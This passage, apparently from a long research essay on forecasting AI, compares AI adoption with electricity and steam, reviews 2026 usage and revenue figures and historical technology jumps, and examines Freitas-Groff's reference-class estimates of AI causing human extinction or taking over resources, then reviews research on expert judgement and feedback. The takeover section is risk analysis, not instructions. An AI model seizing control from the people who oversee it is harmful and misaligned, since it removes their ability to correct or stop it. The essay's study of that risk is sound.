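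AI can also help with its own installation. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory or teach the foreman how to run it, whereas an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and explain to the staff how to use it. Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, notes that nobody has to build a factory to deploy a new algorithm. How much time this saves depends on what caused the earlier delays:

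| Cause of delay | Earlier example | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | Mills waited for boilers that made high pressure economical | Probably, if AI can do AI research |
| Old equipment that still works | Owners kept factories with shafts and belts | Often in office work, less where a job needs robots or new buildings |
| Habits and skills | Managers had to learn new layouts and hire differently | Partly, since AI can teach people or do the work, but someone must agree to the change |
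| Law and politics | Town governments regulated power companies | Only a little, because people make these decisions |

The counterargument is therefore strongest for work that consists of handling information and weakest for hospitals, building sites and anything that needs a regulator's approval.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies another crux by comparing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI improves through repeated contact with real users, so slow adoption also slows invention. In *AI 2027*, progress inside the laboratory doesn't depend on adoption. This is plausible for mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without feedback from users, but an AI system learning to run a hospital would probably need experience in a real one.

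### Use, revenue and productivity in 2026

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares the adoption of AI with that of technologies from electricity to the internet and finds that AI has spread faster than most. The comparison favors AI somewhat, because households had to wait for wiring before they could use electricity, but most could use ChatGPT on a phone or computer they already owned.

Trying a product is also different from relying on it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. About a year after companies began releasing them, 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users were using them each day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive that O'Reilly reports.

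AI use at work has since grown faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasts had been about 4%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030.

Revenue has also beaten forecasts. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. *AI 2027* projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

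Revenue is better evidence of serious use than the number of users, because customers are paying. But it measures what they spend rather than what they gain, and some may be experimenting. Revenue is also still small, since $100 billion is less than 0.1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Steam engines earned a similar share of Britain's national income before 1800, when steam was adding almost nothing to growth.

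As Todd and most other forecasters predicted, AI hasn't yet had a large effect on output or employment. This supports the electricity comparison less than it seems to, because both sides should have expected no visible surge so far. Suppose AI cut the time needed for those 5.7% of work tasks by a quarter. If the tasks were of average length, this would save about 1.4% of working time, or almost 0.5 percentage points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release. That is more than steam added at its peak, but hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in national statistics. The figures for use and revenue are evidence against a long delay in adoption, but they don't show that productivity gains will follow quickly.

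### Which past technology will AI resemble?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked its members for the probability that AI will have reached each level of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On this scale, credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity a "technology of the century" (level 8), agriculture a "technology of the millennium" (level 9) and the rise of humans a "technology of the epoch" (level 10).

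In summer 2025 the experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium, as Wladawsky-Berger reports. Victoria Bazir, writing for an online magazine, reports 63% for at least a technology of the century, which leaves 31% for that level alone. The panel answered again in April and May 2026:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
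|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Millennium or epoch | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

In 2026 the experts gave 24% to "millennium" and 11% to "epoch", the top two levels, for a total of 35%. The superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The general public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' most common first choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. All of these answers came before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs.

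Experts who answer this question are in effect choosing a reference class, and they can divide their probability among several, which represents their uncertainty more honestly than having to pick one. But the scale groups technologies by the size of their effects, not by how those effects came about, so an expert can choose electricity without thinking that AI works or spreads like electricity.

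Experts who expect AI to match electricity by 2040 are using electricity as a guide to the size of AI's effects, but they expect those effects to arrive sooner than electricity's did. The year 2040 is 18 years after ChatGPT's release. In 1899, 18 years after the first generating stations, electricity had done little for business.

### How often does technology jump?

Narayanan's condition is that no discontinuity occurs, so it matters how common discontinuities are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes an AI Impacts study of 38 technological trends. At each point in a trend, the researchers projected the earlier record forward as a straight line or an exponential curve. They then measured how many years ahead of this projection the next advance was, at the old rate of progress.

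Nuclear weapons were a sharp break from earlier progress in explosives. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate.

The researchers found ten events that clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead, and five that clearly put one between ten and 100 years ahead. Another 48 events also looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too erratic or poorly recorded to be sure. About a third of the trends studied had at least one large, clear jump. The share is probably lower among trends in general, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

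On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump per year, or about 1% per decade. That suggests an abrupt leap in any one measure of AI is unlikely. But large jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends, which may be a better guide for a field that progresses quickly. The study included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no substantial jump in either, though Grace points out that two is a small sample.

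A technical jump doesn't necessarily change society. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause explosions. Meanwhile, the researchers found no clear jump from the printing press, the cotton gin or penicillin in the measures they checked.

Several jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts (2015) counts the flight as equal to 351 years of progress at the rate ships had been improving. The jump would have astonished anyone who followed only ships, but it might have been predictable from the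 range and speed of aeroplanes.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 look similar. OpenAI's October release solved about as many famous conjectures as would have been solved in ten years at the old rate. If that rate is accurate, the release roughly qualifies as a moderate jump. Yet AI's scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Ordinary jobs may have thresholds too. An AI system that needs constant checking saves an employer little, but a somewhat more reliable one could save much more.

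Jumps also tended to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

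## Which past cases bear on humans losing control to AI?

Steam engines and electric motors never competed with people, so their history can't show whether AI might take control from humans or wipe them out. People who worry about this often compare AI with humanity, whose arrival was disastrous for many large animals. The fullest attempt to estimate the odds from such comparisons is *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff that won a $37,500 second prize in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest.

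Freitas-Groff considers two possible results of building AGI more capable than people. The first is human extinction. The second is "takeover", the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would end up controlling. The tables show the estimates for the first 50 years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted, for extinction | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
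| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Published risks from asteroids, bioweapons and the like | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that the next is fatal, given that none has been | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI incidents | Past deaths, extrapolated to eight billion | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
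| Product defects | Serious or deadly faults in cars, drugs and meat | 0–59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted, for takeover | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of land, living matter and wildlife taken over | 0–50% | 6.0% | 0.01% |
| States and corporations | Share of spending, assets, jobs and citizens | 5–50% | 20% | 29% |
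| Major inventions | Chance that one transforms the world | 1–18% | 14% | 9% |
| Current AI | Share of work or output that automation could take over | 34–69% | 31% | 56% |

### Asteroids, governments and car recalls

Known threats give by far the lowest figures. Freitas-Groff includes them because AI is another thing people argue could end humanity, and because killing everyone is difficult whatever the cause. But unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI might hunt for survivors, so Freitas-Groff expects these figures to be too low. They could also be too high, since scientists understand asteroids much better than the danger from AI.

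States and corporations are arguably the only superhuman intelligences that exist so far. Government spending equals about 44% of US output, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. Freitas-Groff halves such figures to give equal weight to two scenarios, one in which AI gains resources quickly and one in which it gains almost none within 50 years. An obvious weakness of this reference class is that governments and companies consist of people. Citizens pay taxes partly because they get something back, and a citizen is hardly a resource that the state has taken from someone else.

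Freitas-Groff fitted statistical curves to deaths linked to AI systems and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths. The data contained a few dozen fatal incidents at most, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. Freitas-Groff considers AI incidents uninformative about extinction, and product defects only slightly more informative. Manufacturers recall 59% of car models within 50 years, but only 8% for a fault that could kill. The chance that tainted meat kills someone is about two in ten billion. Nobody knows which kind of fault a catastrophic AI would resemble, and recalls also become more common when society gets stricter about safety.

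### Estimating a risk from zero catastrophes

No invention has ever wiped out humanity, but that doesn't make the risk from the next one zero. Freitas-Groff estimates it with a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half a virtual success and half a virtual failure instead of one of each. Statisticians call this starting point a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *n* harmless inventions, the variant gives:

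chance that the next one is fatal = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

To find *n*, Freitas-Groff went through a Wikipedia timeline and picked out inventions that could plausibly have seemed to threaten extinction. The published results imply about 81 inventions, or about nine if related ones are grouped. The chance is 0.5/10, or 5%, with nine and 0.5/82, or 0.6%, with 81. This eightfold difference comes entirely from whether related inventions are counted separately.

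The 0.5 in the formula comes entirely from the prior. More harmless inventions can shrink the estimate, but its size always depends on how much of a catastrophe the forecaster added at the start:

| Virtual observations added | Nine harmless inventions | 81 harmless inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 catastrophe, 1 harmless (Laplace) | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 catastrophe, 0.5 harmless (Freitas-Groff) | 5.0% | 0.6% |
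| 0.1 catastrophe, 0.9 harmless | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Freitas-Groff also calculates how high the risk could be without making the record very surprising. If every threatening invention had a 40% chance of killing everyone, there would still be a 1% chance that none of nine did so. For 81 inventions, a risk of only 5.5% each gives the same 1% chance. The record is good evidence against a very high risk per invention, but only if the 81 inventions are separate trials.

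The formula also treats every invention as equally dangerous and ignores near misses. It counts nuclear weapons as harmless so far, yet John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*). If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year. But the formula also ignores how long humans have survived, so Freitas-Groff suggests treating its result as an upper limit.

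### Could anyone have observed a past extinction?

If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate the risk of such catastrophes because observers can only find themselves in histories without one. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies similar reasoning to disasters that could destroy the Earth. If observers were guaranteed to see a record without such a catastrophe, that record may seem to be no evidence about the risk. Discarding the record would leave only the prior, and setting *n* to zero in Freitas-Groff's formula gives a 50% chance that the next threatening invention is fatal.

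Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is evidence of low risk, even though no survivor could have observed anything else. He imagines a planet where each period has an unknown chance, *P*, of a supervolcano eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Suppose the inhabitants find traces of two eruptions in 22 periods, or one per 11.

The case for a correction starts from the fact that histories with many eruptions rarely leave survivors. If *P* were 50%, survivors would typically still find only one eruption per 11 periods. Ćirković and colleagues therefore suggest that the true risk could be 5.5 times the observed rate. But the inhabitants should also ask how likely their whole record is, including their own survival, under each value of *P*. For a record with two eruptions and 20 quiet periods, in a given order:

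probability = *P*² × (1 − *P*)²⁰ × 0.1²

This record is about 5,000 times more likely if *P* is 1/11 than if *P* is 1/2. The chance of surviving two eruptions is 0.1² in both cases, so it doesn't affect this ratio. A planet with an eruption every other period would probably have no life left after 22 periods, so finding anyone alive is strong evidence that eruptions are rarer than that. Thomas adds that a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth would reach the same conclusion from the same record.

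This reply is persuasive, although philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. If the reply is right, Freitas-Groff's 5% needs no correction for observer selection.

The bias may be small even if Thomas is wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. If the ability to study one's own past arises by chance at a constant rate, they find that correcting for observer selection raises their upper limits by less than a factor of two. This is because a species that faced a high risk and got lucky would usually have developed science early, and would see only a short history behind it. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes a very long time to develop, which they find implausible. But their limit covers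 only dangers that early humans also faced, so it doesn't apply to AI.

### What happened when humans arrived

The comparison with newly dominant species gets the most weight in Freitas-Groff's total, and it includes the highest single estimates. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths) died out soon after people reached them. Freitas-Groff then asks what clever species do on average. No other ape is known to have driven another species to extinction, so this means dividing the human figure by the number of species in the class:

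| Newly clever species | Average share of megafauna species lost |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The eight great apes | 6.3% |
| All 450 primates | 0.1% |

Choosing among these rows requires knowing whether intelligence caused the extinctions. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate, so being cleverer is evidently not enough. Human history suggests the same, since people with modern anatomy existed for well over 100,000 years before most of the extinctions. Over that time they spread across the world and accumulated better tools and techniques. If these changes were what mattered, humans may be the only member of the relevant class. AI systems might belong in it too, since they learn from what people have written and can be copied, but we can't determine that from fossils.

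The evidence that humans caused most of the losses is strong. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 of the 57 plant-eating mammal species weighing over a tonne died out, while very few small animals did. Earlier ice ages, some of them harsher, had no such effect. The dates also range from more than 40,000 years ago in Australia to about 600 years ago in New Zealand, which is hard to explain by global climate change. Most large species that survived also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* finds signs of this in the genomes of 91% of the 139 species it covers, and human expansion explains the pattern better than climate does.

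Some researchers still disagree. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (July 2026) calls the evidence for South America inconclusive. In Australia, the best-known physical evidence of butchery was a cut kangaroo bone from Mammoth Cave. Archer, Akerman and colleagues scanned it and concluded in *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) that someone cut it long after the animal died, probably after the bone had fossilised. Archer had helped make the original claim of butchery. The finding removes some direct evidence for hunting, but it doesn't explain why large animals disappeared at such different times around the world.

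Neanderthals may be a closer comparison than mammoths, because they lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and needed the same resources. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of its relatives to extinction. The base rate depends on which species one counts. If *Homo sapiens* wiped out only the Neanderthals, the rate is about 6%, or one of the roughly 18 known species in the human genus. But most of the 18 had disappeared before *Homo sapiens* spread around the world. Every other human species still alive at that point has since vanished, so counting only those gives a rate of 100% if *Homo sapiens* was to blame each time. Neanderthals also interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and many living people carry some of their DNA, so it is debatable whether their disappearance resembles the extinction that people fear from AI.

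Large animals fared much better where they had long lived alongside humans. By Freitas-Groff's figures, 62–80% of megafauna died out in Australia and the Americas, where people arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. This somewhat supports the idea that AI would be more dangerous if it became powerful abruptly. But the animals in Africa and Eurasia had many generations to adapt to humans, and we may have only years to adapt to AI.

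The most important difference is that people design AI, while mammoths had no influence on how humans turned out. Freitas-Groff says the species figures may be too high for this reason, but leans slightly towards thinking they are too low because AI could be so much more intelligent than people. The effect of design depends on whether developers can make AI systems care about the right things. Even among animals, the dominant species' attitude matters as well as its power. Europe's wild bison have increased more than 160-fold since the 1960s, which Svenning and colleagues attribute partly to greater public tolerance of large animals. But no extinct animal could try to shape the goals of a more capable species, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed.

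### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff concludes that reference classes support anywhere from a 1 in 10,000 to a 1 in 6 chance of extinction from AI by 2070. A forecaster who relies mainly on known threats will land near the bottom of this range or below it. Counting genera instead of species gives a result close to the top. Two-thirds of megafauna genera died out, and dividing that fraction by the four genera of great apes gives about 17%.

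The result also depends heavily on the method of averaging. With Freitas-Groff's weights, the arithmetic mean of the extinction estimates is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, more than 100 times lower. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities, while the geometric mean used here multiplies the odds and takes a root. If one class gives a 10% risk and another gives 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Lowering the second estimate to 0.00001% hardly changes the arithmetic mean but reduces the geometric mean to about 0.01%.

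A geometric mean makes sense when several people roughly estimate the same number, but here the classes represent rival ideas about what AI is like. If there is a 50% chance that the 10% class is right, the risk is at least 5%, however low the other estimate is. The arithmetic mean therefore seems more suitable, but it depends heavily on the weight given to the class with the highest risk, and Freitas-Groff chose that weight partly by intuition.

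Freitas-Groff's range for takeover is 5% to 60%, because the class averages run from 6% for dominant species to 56% for current AI. The combined means are 16% (arithmetic) and 26% (geometric), but some of the calculations look wrong. The geometric mean is 26% for the first 50 years and 3% for the long run, although no class has a higher figure for 50 years than for the long run. The seven forecasts of AI's share of the economy after 50 years all exceed 52%, so their average can't be 31%.

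The takeover figures also don't measure the probability that humans lose control, because an AI system that runs a factory exactly as its owner wishes would count towards AI's share of resources. Freitas-Groff expects the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes humans permanently losing power without dying out, to be between the extinction and takeover figures. That range is too wide to settle much, but AI researchers disagree even more. In a large survey that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites, their estimates of the risk of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%.

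## Do people judge worse when they get no quick feedback?

AI researchers can put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0% to 100% partly because no outcome has yet proved any of them wrong. People raise three different worries about forecasts like these: forecasters who never learn how they did may not become skilled, distant events may be too hard for anyone to predict, and nobody can tell which forecasters are good until the outcomes are known. One of these problems can occur without the others. For example, someone who learned to forecast on elections might be good at forecasting a question about 2060 but have no way to prove it.

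Over decades of research, psychologists have found that people generally need feedback to become skilled. But many people get feedback without improving, and skill learned on one task often doesn't carry over to another.

### When to trust an expert's hunch

The psychologist Gary Klein was impressed by the fire commanders he studied. After more than a decade of fires, they could think of one plausible plan, imagine carrying it out, and adjust it if they foresaw a problem, so they rarely compared options. Other researchers found that nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, sometimes from signs that weren't yet in the medical literature.

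Kahneman, by contrast, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army early in his career and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

The two men expected to disagree about expert intuition. Instead Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agree that it deserves trust only under two conditions:

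- The environment is regular enough to offer cues that reliably go with what happens next.
- The expert has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

There are probably some signs before a burning building collapses, but probably no public signs of a share price's next move, because traders would already have acted on them. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands but learn which bets pay off over time. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions, since people also feel sure when flimsy evidence happens to be consistent.

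Kahneman and Klein use "intuition" to mean recognising a familiar pattern. Many AGI forecasts come from explicit calculations instead, but someone still has to judge the inputs, such as Davidson's first-trial probability. Nobody has watched enough AGI projects succeed or fail to recognise a promising project.

### How feedback misleads

Decision researcher Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues to diagnose typhoid before other symptoms appeared. His diagnoses always proved correct because his unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. He had clear feedback, but it led him to believe wrongly that he was good at diagnosis.

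*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) traces such errors to a mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases they then judge. Its main example is a manager who hires people using a test and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose the manager hires 50 of 200 applicants and 40 of them do well. If 120 of the 150 rejected applicants would also have done well, the test did no better than random selection. But the manager sees only the 80% success rate among those hired, which makes the test look good. The manager may also give the new recruits excellent mentors, then credit the test for the results.

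Delayed feedback causes a different problem. Kahneman and Klein note that financial professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. They may then extend the confidence they earned on short-term judgements to long-term ones. Vague forecasts make this worse, because almost any outcome will seem to fit a forecast that a government "could face difficulties".

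People may learn little even from a prompt, clear outcome, because once they know what happened, they tend to believe they expected it. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), cite evidence that giving people the right answers can increase overconfidence through this hindsight bias. Writing down a probability beforehand makes it harder for people to misremember what they expected.

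### Comparing professions

Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players learn their results quickly, and Kelly and Mandel report that they are very well calibrated. Clinicians making diagnoses, cancer specialists predicting trial results and executives predicting the stock market are often overconfident. The contrast fits the theory, since a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether the diagnosis was right.

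But performance varies within both professions. *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995) describes both excellent and poor performance by physicians on diagnosis and prognosis. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. They get less practice with hail because it is rarer, but it may also be harder to predict.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared a much wider range of occupations. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, insurance analysts and five other groups. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

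Lack of feedback is only one possible reason for the difference. Many of the successful groups judge things that stay the same while someone examines them, such as soil or a set of accounts, whereas most of the unsuccessful ones judge how people will behave. Shanteau's explanations include how predictable the outcomes are and how much experience the judges have, as well as feedback. Since these tend to go together, comparing professions can't show how much feedback alone matters.

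Researchers also hold professions to different standards. They often treat firefighters as experts because fellow firefighters consider them experts, but they compare clinicians with the best available formula, so a clinician could outperform every novice and still fall short by doing worse than the formula.

Intelligence analysts seldom get prompt or thorough feedback, but Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 of their forecasts that found them underconfident rather than overconfident. Related work found that underconfidence was strongest where analysts probably faced the most pressure to account for their judgements, perhaps because a cautious forecast attracts less blame. Without feedback to correct them, forecasters may become overconfident or underconfident depending on which their employers or audiences reward.

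People who are skilled at a familiar task can also be poor at a closely related one. Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of successful groups, and Terence Tao is one of the most accomplished, yet the date he suggested for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than 20 years too late. Mathematicians constantly find out whether their proofs work, but they almost never learn how accurate their guesses about the dates of famous proofs were.

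### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included students' results and whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. A review published in 2000 covered 136 such studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in eight, while the other 65 showed no difference.

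Poor feedback may explain some of this, but Kahneman and Klein emphasise that the cues in these tasks were weak and that people use weak cues inconsistently. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians looked at patients' scores on 11 personality scales and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses, and tested it on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

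This is possible because a formula gives the same answer every time. Suppose the rule that a clinician roughly follows has a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, but half the variation in the clinician's judgements is random. The judgements themselves will have a lower correlation:

0.4 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28

Applying the rule consistently brings the correlation back to 0.4, although the clinician has learned nothing.

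Statistical rules can therefore work where good intuition can't develop. But building a reliable one takes a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, trustworthy variables and conditions that are unlikely to change. A bank deciding which loans to approve has thousands of past loans to learn from. Davidson's model has the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same inputs, but there are no similar cases to fit it to, so that answer could be wrong every time.

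### What feedback changes in experiments

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them feedback on how they had done. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. People evidently don't need years of feedback to learn how sure to be, but someone who forecasts decade-long trends may never collect even 200 results.

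The kind of feedback matters too. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) compared feedback on people's performance with "environmental" feedback, which is information about the subject they were judging. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence. Environmental feedback improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning shows no discrimination. Forecasters can therefore become less overconfident without learning anything more about the subject.

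Kelly and Mandel's own study shows how easily that can be mistaken for better judgement. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial calibration course with repeated tests and feedback. The analysts answered two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. They gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure, and said how sure they were that statements such as "New York is larger than Tokyo" were true or false.

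Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to one. The final figure is so small because opposite errors on the two tasks nearly cancelled out. The analysts started out overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. After the course, they were less overconfident about the ranges but even more underconfident about the statements. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other.

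The course seems mainly to have taught people to be less confident, which helps only those who were overconfident. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice. Still, testing only the ranges would have made the course look very effective.

### What tournament training added

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored forecasting tournaments on world events. A typical question was whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and reports that training, working in teams and putting the best forecasters together all improved accuracy.

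The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared people randomly assigned to training with untrained people in all four years. Training improved average Brier scores by 6–12%, depending on the year. In the second year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.39 and trained ones 0.34, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

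Both groups could see their scores, so the experiment measured what instruction adds to feedback. It didn't measure feedback itself, since no group forecast without learning the outcomes. The nearest thing to a test compares newcomers with people who had already taken part for a year:

| Untrained forecasters | Newcomers' average score | Returning forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Second year | 0.39 | 0.39 |
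| Third year | 0.33 | 0.36 |

A year of scored forecasts produced no measurable improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the returning forecasters had chosen to come back, but one would expect the keenest people to do that. Forecasters who updated each forecast more often did better, perhaps because they learned from the practice or because they followed the news more closely.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. Overconfidence was only 3% overall, and 1% among trained people working in teams. An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence over the following year, whereas the gains in earlier laboratory studies had faded. The forecasters were volunteers, many with graduate degrees, so training might not work as well for everyone.

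*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that differences in skill among 743 participants were surprisingly consistent over two years and 199 events. Intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork all predicted who did well. Scoring people's forecasts may have done more to identify good forecasters than to improve their skill.

The training also provides some evidence about reference classes ("comparison classes" in the training materials). In the final year, trained forecasters marked which of ten principles they had used to explain each forecast. Comparison classes were the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy. Chang and colleagues take this as support for the outside view, even on events that seem unique. But forecasters chose when to use the principle, and they may have used it mainly where a good comparison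 was available.

### Does the skill carry over?

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. People can also fail to transfer what they learn when the task hardly changes. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (2016) describes an experiment on auctions for something worth the same to every bidder. The winner is usually the person who overestimated its value the most. With practice, people learn to bid below their own estimates. When more bidders join, the highest estimate is likely to be further off, so everyone should lower their bids more, but people don't lower them enough. They had apparently learned how much to subtract in the original auction without understanding why.

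The IARPA tournaments covered more varied questions than any laboratory task, so their participants probably learned something more general. But each tournament lasted about nine months, so the results offer no direct evidence that skill at forecasting the next few months carries over to forecasting the next few decades.

### Which AI forecasts provide useful feedback?

Forecasting scores on AI benchmarks meets most of the conditions for learning. Forecasting transformative AI doesn't:

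| Condition | Benchmark scores | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome comes quickly | Often within months | Perhaps in decades, or never |
| The outcome is clear | Usually, since it is a number | People may disagree about whether it has happened |
| Forecasters see many cases | Yes, across many models and tests | No completed cases |
| Forecasters see a fair sample | Partly, since developers choose which scores to publicise | No sample exists |
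| Forecasts don't affect the outcome | Mostly, though developers may aim for a popular target | Warnings may lead to precautions |
| Old patterns continue | Often, until a new method breaks them | Unknown |

Benchmarks aren't a perfectly kind environment, because the pace of progress can change. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can still learn in a changing environment if the changes follow a pattern they have already seen, as the seasons do. A forecaster who has watched scores on several benchmarks start low, climb quickly and level off near the maximum has some idea of how scores on the next one will change.

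Feedback on forecasts of transformative AI is plainly inadequate, but it is less clear whether the environment is regular. There might be good early signs that nobody has had a chance to learn, or there might be none, in which case more practice wouldn't help. Even the outcome could be hard to interpret. If people warn of a catastrophe and it doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have led people to prevent the catastrophe.

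Practice on benchmarks can improve a forecaster's calibration and knowledge of AI, both relevant to transformative AI. But Hogarth and colleagues describe predicting beyond the range of past data as a typical wicked problem. Someone who forecasts next year's benchmark scores well may know very little about how hospitals will use AI or what happens once AI does most AI research. Questions about AI revenue and the use of AI at work are more closely related to transformative AI and still resolve within a year or two.

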